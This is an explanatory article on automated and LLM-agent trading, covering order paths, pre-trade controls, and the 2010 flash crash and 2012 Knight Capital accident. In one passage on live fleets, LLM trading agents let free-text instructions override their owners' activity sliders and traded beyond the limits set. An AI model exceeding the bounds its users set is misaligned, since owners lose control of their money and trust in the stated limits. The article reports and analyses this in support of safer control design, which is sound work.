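# AI in automated trading: how decisions become orders without human review

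## How a trading decision becomes an order, and where a person can stop it

In automated trading, software buys and sells shares, futures, currencies and other instruments by sending its own orders to a market. The practice spread through the industry in the 2000s, after screens had replaced floor trading. *Quant 4.0* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that computer algorithms now account for over 60 percent of US share volume. Most of this software follows fixed rules or statistical models. Since about 2022, developers have also built trading agents that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. An LLM agent reads prices and news, picks a trade and calls a tool that places the order, all by itself. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of such agents and their components.

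Every trading system has two parts. The decision layer, human or software, chooses what to trade, how much, when and at what price. The execution layer turns that choice into orders, sends them to a market and manages them until they are filled or cancelled. A trader who reads a computer's forecast and then types in the order links the two layers and can refuse to trade. Many firms have removed this manual step. Under tight coupling, a decision becomes a live order without waiting for anyone to check it. Protection then has to come from limits set beforehand or from people who notice trouble after it starts.

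### From market data to fill

Suppose a fund's software decides to buy 50,000 shares at about $40 each. It starts with market data, the stream of quotes and trades that exchanges publish, and computes a signal from it, such as a forecast that the price will rise within the day. The decision layer turns the signal into a parent order to buy 50,000 shares by two o'clock for at most $40.20 each. An execution algorithm splits the parent order into child orders, perhaps 500 of them for 100 shares each. Each child order must pass automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, before it reaches the market, and a router picks the exchange or other venue that will receive it. There the order either meets an opposite order immediately or waits in the order book for one. It is filled when the venue's matching engine pairs it with an opposite order.

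A person could intervene anywhere along this path, with less and less effect towards the end.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Market data | Quotes, trades and news arrive | Switch off a faulty feed |
| Signal | The program computes a forecast | Suspend the strategy |
| Decision | The parent order takes shape | Approve, change or refuse the whole trade |
| Pre-trade controls | Automatic checks pass or reject each order | Set the limits beforehand; release an order that a warning holds up |
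| Routing | Software sends child orders to venues | Pause the rest of the parent |
| Venue | The order waits in the book | Ask for cancellation, which may come too late |
| Fill | Buyer and seller have a trade | Trade the other way or, rarely, ask for a review of the price |

The parent order is the best place for a human check, because it shows the whole trade on one line before any of it has been executed. But a check there cannot catch later errors. If the execution algorithm sends every child order twice, for example, the approved parent order still looks correct.

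That is why firms check each order again before it executes. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, places pre-trade controls with the trader, the broker and the exchange. All three may cap the size of an order. The trader's cap reflects its appetite for risk, the broker's reflects the limit agreed for that customer, and the exchange's reflects how much the market can absorb. Other checks reject an order if its price is too far from the current one, or if the position would grow too large once the open orders fill as well. A message throttle limits how many messages a system may send per second, though FIA says it should never reject a cancellation. A repeated-execution limit disables a strategy after a set number of identical fills until an authorised person turns it back on.

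These checks catch different mistakes. A size cap of $1 million stops a trader who types three zeros too many, but not a faulty loop that sends $4,000 orders all afternoon. A firm needs a limit on position, message rate or repetitions to stop the loop. FIA also wants systems to refuse any order in an instrument that has no size limit set, so that a forgotten setting blocks trading in that instrument instead of leaving order size unlimited.

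A hard block is a control that the trader cannot override. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss, so it depends on someone reading it. When software submits the order, the warning has no effect unless a programmer has written the software to stop in response.

Shen (2021), in *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls*, argues that manual control cannot keep up, so the order management system itself must run checks when it accepts a parent order, creates each child order, routes orders and sends messages to the venue. In Shen's hypothetical example, a hard limit of $128 million on incoming parent orders takes about two lines of code, but managing the limit is harder. Someone must own the number and record the reason for it, and the firm must control who can overwrite it. If the limit rejects many orders, the firm must find out whether clients are mistyping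 or trading more. If the largest real position never exceeds 30 percent of the limit, the limit is probably too loose to catch a mistake. The firm also needs a way to let legitimate larger orders through.

Shen's one exception to automation is the kill switch, which a person triggers with a command or an on-screen button. It immediately cancels a system's open orders and blocks new ones. FIA regards it as a last resort and calls it potentially redundant where good pre-trade controls exist at every level, though US and EU rules require some kill switches and pre-trade controls. A trading venue's circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, usually for a few minutes, when prices move too far, for example 5 percent from the previous settlement price. It responds only to prices, so a firm can lose a great deal through many small trades without triggering it.

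### Why a fill stands

An open order is an offer that nobody has accepted, so the sender can withdraw it. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Cancellation of Orders* gives the usual rule that a broker can cancel an order as long as it has not matched, but there are exceptions. According to *Cancel a pending order*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, if a customer tries to cancel an ordinary order for a Nasdaq-listed share between 9:25 and 9:30 a.m., the order will stay pending until the opening auction.

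A cancellation is also a message, and it works only if it reaches the matching engine before a matching order does. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), which presents the German exchange group's measurements of its own system, shows that in short bursts messages arrive faster than the system can process them. The messages then queue, so cancelling an order takes longer at the times when a trader is most likely to want to cancel.

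Unlike an unfilled order, a fill binds another party. Within the same second, the counterparty may have resold the shares or hedged them, so undoing the first trade would leave it with a position it never chose. FIA therefore wants error policies to aim for all trades to stand. When a trade cannot stand, FIA prefers correcting the price to cancelling the trade, because a new price changes what the trade was worth but leaves everyone's holdings, and the decisions based on them, intact.

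Even after a trade executes, an officer of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, can declare it null and void if its price falls outside numerical thresholds. Nasdaq's filing in the Federal Register (2009) gives a member 30 minutes from execution to request a review, and Nasdaq's rule text lets an official consider later requests, up to 60 minutes, only for certain trades at extreme prices. Because the test is based on price, a firm that bought a hundred times too many shares at ordinary prices will generally fail it. The firm then has to sell the shares, paying the gap between buying and selling prices and pushing the price down as it sells.

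### Microseconds, minutes and people

Deutsche Börse measured the time between sending out market data and receiving a trader's reaction to it. The exchange's own equipment takes at least 2,787 nanoseconds of this, or about 2.8 millionths of a second. In the most active products, around ten firms react in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so they are competing over the remaining 43 nanoseconds. Some firms start sending an order before they have read the data that is supposed to prompt it. The first bytes reserve a place in the network queue. The price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the market data begin, but the exchange puts flags nearer the front that show, for example, whether a trade has taken place. If the flags show nothing of interest, the firm redirects the half-sent order to an address where the exchange discards it.

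Language models are far slower than conventional trading algorithms. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, give times of under 0.0001 seconds for high-frequency trading and under 0.1 seconds for ordinary algorithmic trading. They also timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several LLMs act as analysts, traders and risk managers and debate each trade. In its fastest configuration, it took a median of more than 240 seconds to reach a decision over five runs. Simpler designs are quicker, but Xia and colleagues still give hundreds of milliseconds for a lightweight model and seconds for one that reasons step by step. Better engineering will reduce part of the delay. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) cut the time its agent needed to look up similar past episodes from about 3.1 seconds to 0.006 by comparing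 market indicators instead of text.

Agents differ in how often they act, which is separate from how long each decision takes. The test agent in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gets a turn every 300 seconds. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide the best record of live use in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which describes two fleets that their own laboratory ran. In one, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, each through an agent that acted about every five minutes. In the other, agents woke on schedules of 15 minutes to four hours, or on triggers they had set themselves.

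There is no comparable measurement for people, and a single number would be misleading anyway. A person can press a button on cue in a fraction of a second. But someone already watching the right screen may need several seconds to notice a problem, work out which system is causing it and decide to stop it, and anyone else may need many minutes.

High-frequency systems are therefore roughly a million times too fast for a person to review each order. Ordinary execution algorithms are also too fast, because they send hundreds of child orders, each in a fraction of a second. Most LLM agents trade slowly enough for such review. The 3,505 accounts produced about 300,000 actions on the blockchain in three weeks, or roughly four a day per owner. An owner could have read every one, but the operator of the whole fleet could not have, because the agents made 441 purchases in the busiest minute.

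### Why firms leave out the waiting step

One reason is that prices go stale. Xia and colleagues write that an order is no longer valid if the computation takes longer than the opportunity lasts, even if the idea behind it was good. A person who approves a purchase at $40.00 after a minute's thought may find that the shares now cost $40.10. The problem is worse for a firm that keeps standing offers to buy and sell, since a faster rival will take any offer the firm hasn't updated to reflect the news. When several firms spot the same mispricing, the first order to arrive gets the trade.

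Large orders are automated for a different reason. Trying to buy 50,000 shares at once drives up the price, so the order has to go out in pieces, over hours and across several venues. Deutsche Börse's *25 Years of IPO* recounts how brokers came to sell this slicing to asset managers as a service, and how from around 2006 they placed their algorithms in or near the exchanges' own data centres so that orders would arrive faster. Pausing for approval between slices also has a drawback. Shen points out that in thinly traded shares, whatever an algorithm does not trade now is added to what it must trade later, in less time.

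Neither reason applies strongly to the LLM agents now in use. Barton and colleagues' second fleet traded crypto derivatives, mostly with play money at live prices, and held positions for a median of about two hours, so waiting a minute for the owner's approval would seldom have mattered. Coupling frees these users to be elsewhere while their agents trade in a market that never closes. That convenience is a real benefit, but a user or broker can weigh it against the risk in a way that a high-frequency firm cannot.

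### Four degrees of delegation

How much a person hands over to the system varies a good deal:

1. The system advises. It offers a forecast or a recommendation, and a person decides and enters the order.
2. The system drafts the order and a person approves it before it goes out. This is a human in the loop.
3. The system trades by itself while a person watches and can intervene, a human on the loop.
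4. The system trades by itself, and only automatic limits restrain it.

Under delegated autonomy, a system may trade within stated limits without asking for approval of each order. A firm may use several arrangements in a single trade, as when a portfolio manager approves the parent order and an algorithm sends the child orders unattended. The difference between watched and unwatched systems is also smaller than it appears in the list, because when a human on the loop steps away, only the system's automatic limits remain.

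Stated limits bind an agent only if some part of the system enforces them, and Barton and colleagues show how they can fail. Owners in both fleets set five sliders, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification, and could add instructions in plain language. In the first fleet, the sliders took precedence. An agent on the lowest activity setting traded somewhat more if its owner urged it to in the text, but stayed within bounds. In the second fleet, the text often overrode the sliders, and agents traded far more often than their activity setting allowed. The owners had read the sliders as commitments.

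### Exposure before a stop

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much a faulty system can trade before someone or something halts it:

exposure = orders per second × average order value × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

A hypothetical faulty system sends 100 orders a second of $2,000 each, or $200,000 a second. Staff need eight minutes to notice the fault, a minute and a half to decide what to do and half a minute to shut the system down. In those ten minutes it trades $120 million. Better-trained staff might halve the time, but the system would still trade $60 million. With an automatic limit on total value that acts after one second, it would trade $200,000.

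By the same arithmetic, a single LLM agent looks harmless if it places one $2,000 order every five minutes, because that is only $4,000 in ten minutes. But if a broker has 10,000 customers whose agents share a model, and the same fault affects all of them, the orders total $40 million in those ten minutes, and no owner sees more than two odd trades.

The formula measures turnover, not loss. If half the orders buy and half sell the same share, the firm ends the ten minutes with no position but has lost the gap between buying and selling prices on each round trip. At 0.1 percent on $60 million of round trips, that is $60,000. If all the orders buy, the firm holds $120 million of shares, and a fall of 2 percent costs it $2.4 million. Its own orders also push the price up, so it buys at ever higher prices and then has to sell as the price falls. The loss may be smaller because some orders never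 fill and the account may run out of money first. The formula is least useful when the mistake is a single enormous order, because there is no time to detect it and only a check before the order is sent can help.

### Fast checks outside the model

Xia and colleagues draw a design rule from these differences in speed. A gating layer of deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, should handle stops that must happen in under a millisecond. Language models should run alongside it at their own speed and explain what happened. Position limits, concentration caps, triggers that halt trading after a set loss, and the kill switch should sit outside the model's reasoning, so that nothing the model writes can change them. The survey includes a manual review after a stop, before trading restarts, and asks developers to publish how fast their triggers act and how often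 they fire without cause.

The gate works only if orders are precise enough to check. An instruction such as "raise technology to 20 percent" doesn't specify how many shares to buy or at what price, so the survey recommends orders with strict fields for side, size, limit price and period of validity. It also warns about prototypes that use an LLM to translate a firm's written risk policy into executable rules, because this reintroduces the model's variability into the one layer that should have none. Developers should test such rules against fixed cases.

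These safeguards rest more on engineering judgement than on experiments. Xia and colleagues concede that the literature often mentions them in passing and rarely describes them in enough detail to reproduce. Barton and colleagues provide some evidence from live prices. They required agents to work out, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the venue forcibly closed it. Agents did so in 45 percent of cases, but chose the same position sizes as before. Forced closure was more common when agents stated the distance (5.8 percent against 1.2 percent), probably because those trades were more aggressive. Barton and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to be applied at the point where the order is sent, since the prompt had no effect on position size.

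Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading agents and found no paper that describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the agents had released code, and in those, nothing outside the model enforced a stop-loss or a position limit. None of that code can submit a real order, so the missing controls become dangerous only when someone connects one of these designs to a brokerage account. In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena found that an automatic halt and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes that several hundred such agents otherwise caused.

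## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. No economic news explained either move. The main account of this "flash crash" is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released on 30 September 2010 by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The staffs traced the crash to one large order in an unsettled market. People at a fund group decided on the trade and left its execution to an algorithm, which was conventional software that followed a fixed rule and used no AI.

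### The order and its instruction

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund group based in Kansas. Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed share prices down that day. To protect against a further fall, the group decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, so a fund that sells it gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on the shares the fund owns.

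According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the group could have sold the contracts as a single block, passed the order to a futures broker or managed the sale itself. It chose an algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If 10,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next.

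Rules of this type are common. Lehalle (2013) writes in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* that a rate of 9 percent is not unusual and that instructions to follow 20 percent of market volume are also common. These rules are based on the idea that a busy market can absorb more selling. But volume is only the number of contracts traded, while a large seller needs liquidity, meaning buyers who will take the contracts near the current price. Volume is a fair guide to liquidity on most days, but it was a very bad one on 6 May.

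### Minute by minute

The algorithm started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. For about nine minutes, high-frequency firms and other buyers absorbed its sales. High-frequency firms profit by buying and reselling quickly, and avoid holding much at any moment. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade by account and found that the combined net position of all such short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the order.

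At about 2:41, the high-frequency firms began selling what they had bought. The algorithm was still selling, and the futures price fell by about 3 percent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

Few longer-term buyers were left by then. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staffs called this a "hot potato" effect because the firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

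*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010) describes the last half second before the exchange paused trading. Donohue was chief executive of CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-minis trade. In that half second, the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The last six points took five thousandths of a second and came from stop orders, which turn into sales automatically once the price falls to a preset level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price climbed from 1,056.75 to 1,097 in three minutes.

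Many individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had paused or withdrawn when automatic safety thresholds were triggered, and dealers who normally fill small investors' orders themselves were sending them to the exchanges instead. Some of these orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder bids of as little as a cent that nobody had expected to trade. Accenture shares fell from about $40 to one cent and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

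The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes after it. It sold about twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall.

### How reselling speeds up the algorithm

A simplified example shows how the instruction could go wrong. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the algorithm does, and the algorithm sells 9 percent of the previous minute's total volume. If long-term buyers take its contracts and keep them, its sales settle at just under 1,000 a minute. If high-frequency firms instead buy the contracts and resell each one five times within the minute, each contract the algorithm sells adds six to the volume, and the algorithm sells 9 percent of that larger total in the next minute.

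| Minute | Algorithm's sales with no reselling | With 5 resales of each contract | With 15 resales of each contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 2,196 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 4,062 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 10,619 |

If each contract is resold five times, the pace of selling levels off at about double the normal rate, but with 15 resales it keeps growing until the order is complete. The threshold is about ten resales, because each contract sold then adds about 11 to the volume, and 9 percent of 11 is roughly one more contract to sell. At a rate of 20 percent, the threshold would be four resales.

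Lehalle models a version of this loop that runs through two markets. Market makers buy futures from the algorithm and hedge by selling shares. Other market makers buy those shares and hedge by selling futures, which adds to the futures volume that the algorithm follows. This can happen without any firm's systems malfunctioning. *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013) studies similar back-and-forth trading as a game between traders and explains it as protection against predatory trading by the other side.

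With a cap of 1,500 contracts a minute, the algorithm would have taken at least 50 minutes to complete the order. A minimum price would have halted its sales during the fall, but might have left the fund partly unprotected. A person could have checked either limit before approving the parent order. Someone watching could also have suspended the order in the 13 minutes before the pause, but only if they recognised the rising volume as a warning. Although this algorithm was conventional, an LLM agent that gave the same instruction to the same execution software would create the same risk.

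### The five-second pause

As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, the exchange's Stop Logic safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. A steadier fall does not trigger it, so the contract could lose nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes before the pause. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price.

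CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing fits, since the fall ended at the pause and the rally began almost immediately afterward. A person has very little time to assess a market in five seconds, so much of the response probably came from software.

But another change happened at nearly the same moment. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the public data feed later and later since the crash began, so the feed was showing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery started right afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary and leave open the possibility that the pause had to come first.

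The pause also left the faulty instruction in place, and the algorithm carried on selling when the market reopened. A kill switch at the fund would have stopped the algorithm but not the high-frequency firms' trading or the stop orders already waiting at the exchange.

Stops at a single stock exchange worked less well. The New York Stock Exchange interrupted automatic trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders then went to other venues that had fewer buyers and no equivalent rule. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, and Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Donohue blamed the lack of coordination between exchanges for the continued fall. CME Group had an interest in contrasting its own market favorably with the stock exchanges, but the order of events supports the criticism.

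### Circuit breakers since 2010

US exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In 2010, these could halt trading if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 10, 20 or 30 percent. They had halted trading only once, on 27 October 1997. On 6 May, the Dow fell by just under 10 percent, and by that time of day only a fall of 20 percent would have triggered a halt.

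Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. Under a pilot scheme that began in June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 share paused for five minutes on all venues if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The first pause, in Washington Post Company shares on 16 June, followed three erroneous trades and exposed a weakness in the scheme, which acted only after a trade had taken place at a bad price.

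A system called limit up-limit down began replacing those pauses in 2013. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and venues may not execute trades outside it. For most of the day, the band is 5 percent either way for large companies' shares and 10 percent for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every venue. These bands would block a one-cent trade in a $40 share. Regulators had also banned stub quotes in late 2010.

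The market-wide circuit breakers now measure the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The drop on 6 May 2010 would have triggered the 7 percent halt.

Trading pauses have had mixed results since then. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, and pauses in some of those shares made it harder for arbitrageurs to close the gap. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7 percent circuit breaker halted US trading on four days. The halts gave investors time to think, but prices fell further over the following days because the selling was a response to real bad news.

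Circuit breakers can also make selling worse if traders rush to get out before a halt, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide breakers at 5 and 7 percent in January 2016. They closed the market early twice in four days, and regulators suspended them. The two thresholds were so close that a small further fall after the first halt would trigger the second. All of these breakers respond to price moves whatever their cause, unlike the Bank of England's idea of a market-wide stop for AI trading.

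### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected to the staffs' account the day after its release. The fund's order made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of it executed while prices were rising. The individual orders were small, and other traders could not see their total size.

These figures weaken any claim that the order alone caused the crash, but they are compatible with the staffs' account. A rule based on the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume jumps. If volume doubles, 9 percent of the old volume is only 4.5 percent of the new. The order's share of sales also excludes other firms' resales of its contracts. Prices rose while the algorithm sold faster, which suggests that the shortage of buyers was at least as important as the rate of selling.

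*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts a different objection from the market data firm Nanex, which found that the algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers, and so had no market impact. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite the economists Menkveld and Yueshen, who used data from Waddell & Reed and found that about half the orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Even an offer that waits can hold a price down by absorbing demand from buyers who might otherwise have paid more.

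Critics also blamed high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in high-frequency firms' holdings with price changes second by second and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three previous days. The firms' ordinary trading was enough to produce the rapid reselling. The relationship did change for a slower group of intermediaries. The study is not independent of the staff report, because all four researchers had worked at or for the CFTC and an early version of their analysis fed into the report.

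In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. The charges included spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The authorities alleged that Sarao's software had maintained about $200 million of sell orders on the day of the crash and had changed or replaced them 19,000 times. The CFTC considered Sarao at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders before the crash. CME Group (2015) responded that its own review and the regulators' had both found that the futures market did not cause the crash, although the regulators' staff had traced the trigger to that market. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, but the plea did not settle whether his spoofing had caused the crash. In 2020 he received a year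 of home confinement.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's orders caused the crash, using order-book data accurate to a thousandth of a second. In the hour before the crash, sell orders built up at prices far from the market, consistent with the charges against him. But across a range of sample days, such orders had little or no relationship with later price moves. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the fund's order, combined with the market conditions that day, was enough to explain it. In their simulation, the risk of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who take liquidity to longer-term investors. They could not inspect the algorithms running on 6 May, so they could not rule out that some programs had reacted to Sarao's orders and helped to drive other traders away.

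## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the order router at Knight Capital, a US broker, turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The router carried out sound instructions wrongly, whereas the problem in the flash crash was the instruction itself, which the selling algorithm carried out correctly. Knight's router was conventional software and used no AI.

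Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares and had 1,418 employees, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). The fullest public account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the SEC settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

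### An old function on the eighth server

The router, called SMARS, was part of Knight's execution layer. It received parent orders from the firm's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues where it could find buyers or sellers. It did not choose which shares to trade or how many.

SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. As Power Peg sent child orders, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the function when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer stop when a parent order was complete, but Knight did not notice because it did not retest the function.

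In 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A server with the new code would treat an order marked "yes" as one for the new programme, while a server with the old code would start Power Peg.

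Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Using a new flag would also have prevented the accident, because the eighth server would then have received no signal to start Power Peg.

### Ninety-seven emails

Some of Knight's customers had sent orders for trading before the official opening at 9:30 a.m. SMARS processed these, and from about 8:01 an internal system sent staff emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a direct result of the missed server, and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened and the faulty trading began.

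Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them did not usually read them on arrival. No procedure made any one person responsible for following them up. In the Citigroup accident of 2022, by contrast, a trader overrode on-screen warnings.

In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw cautions against reading too much into the count of 97 emails. Engineers receive many automatic warnings that turn out to be noise, and the SEC did not record whether Knight's staff had seen these messages before or had reason to trust them. If similar emails arrived every morning, ignoring them was understandable, though still dangerous. A firm can assign each type of warning to someone and keep the router disconnected until that person has cleared it. But a false alarm could then keep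 a broker out of the market, so the firm would first have to eliminate most false alarms.

### Repairs on a live system

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each parent order regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

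Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up at the open. The exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes", according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The Wall Street Journal put the call at about 9:35, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012) describes a slower response, in which about ten minutes passed before anyone knew where the orders were coming from and another ten before Knight found the source.

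Staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened, according to two people cited in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*. SMARS remained connected to the market while they searched.

Staff made matters worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Allspaw points out that going back to the last working version is a normal response to trouble after an update. But on those servers, only the new code kept flagged orders away from Power Peg. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, so those servers began to run the faulty function too.

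The SEC does not say when this step happened, but trading volume gives some indication. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that total volume on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. If the times in Arab News are right, the peak came several minutes after Knight had found the source. Removing the new code at around that time would explain the late peak.

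Staff could have disconnected SMARS before looking for the fault. This would have been a serious step, because the router carried at least 1 percent of all US share trading and customers' orders would have had to wait or go to competitors. But it would have cost Knight far less than letting the router run. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and no supervisory procedures to guide staff through an incident. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

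Knight did have a system that automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Whether anyone had a working kill switch for SMARS is less clear. An executive at Citadel, another trading firm, told Markets Media that a kill switch was either missing or had failed. Accounts also differ on who ended the trading. The SEC says Knight stopped the orders, while the Journal's sources said the exchange decided to shut the firm off after calling several times.

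### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks through four million executions in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Each was for about 100 shares, and the average customer order led to almost 19,000 executions. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

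The exposure formula also needs an average trade value, which the SEC does not give. The final positions add up to $6.65 billion, or about $1,660 per execution, so the formula gives:

1,480 executions per second × $1,660 × 2,700 seconds ≈ $6.6 billion

The true turnover may have been higher, because purchases and sales of the same share cancel out in the final position. At a constant pace, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

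| Time of stop | Combined positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One second after the open | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 9:35, when the exchange reportedly called | $740 million | $51 million |
| 9:50, when Knight had reportedly found the source | $3.0 billion | $204 million |
| 10:15, the actual end | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The figures for early stops are probably too high, since volume kept rising until 9:58. Even so, most of the exposure built up after people knew something was wrong, so faster detection would have saved little without a faster decision to stop.

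Knight's holdings and short positions were similar in size, so a general rise or fall in the market would have cost it relatively little. Much of its loss probably came from the effect of its own trading on prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. Goldman Sachs agreed to take over the positions at a discount.

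Nearly all the trades stood. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade. One was Wizzard Software, which had jumped from $3.50 to more than $14. The SEC then refused to reverse the erroneous trades, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda* notes. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that the new trading pauses for individual shares had helped limit the impact. But those pauses responded only to sharp moves, so Knight's router could keep trading any share whose price moved gradually.

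Knight Capital Group (2012) said the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients, but its shareholders fared much worse. Within a week, investors put in $400 million in return for a 73 percent stake. In *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, Wagner (2012) reports a final trading loss of $461.1 million and a further charge of $143 million for damage to Knight's brand and competitive position. Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm, in July 2013.

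### Limits that could not block an order

Knight had automatic checks in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally, but all of these came before SMARS. The 212 orders were small and genuine, so neither an automatic check nor a person would have had reason to reject them. The error arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the market.

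The SEC's main example of a missing control is a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Such a control would let a child order through only if:

shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares, and the router has bought 400 and has an open order for the last 100. Another order for 100 would bring the total to 600, so the control would block it. At Knight, this control would have stopped the excess trading at the first surplus order, but only if it kept its own count outside the router, because the accident began with a counter that no longer worked. It would not have blocked any sales in the flash crash, where the algorithm sold exactly the number of contracts in the parent order.

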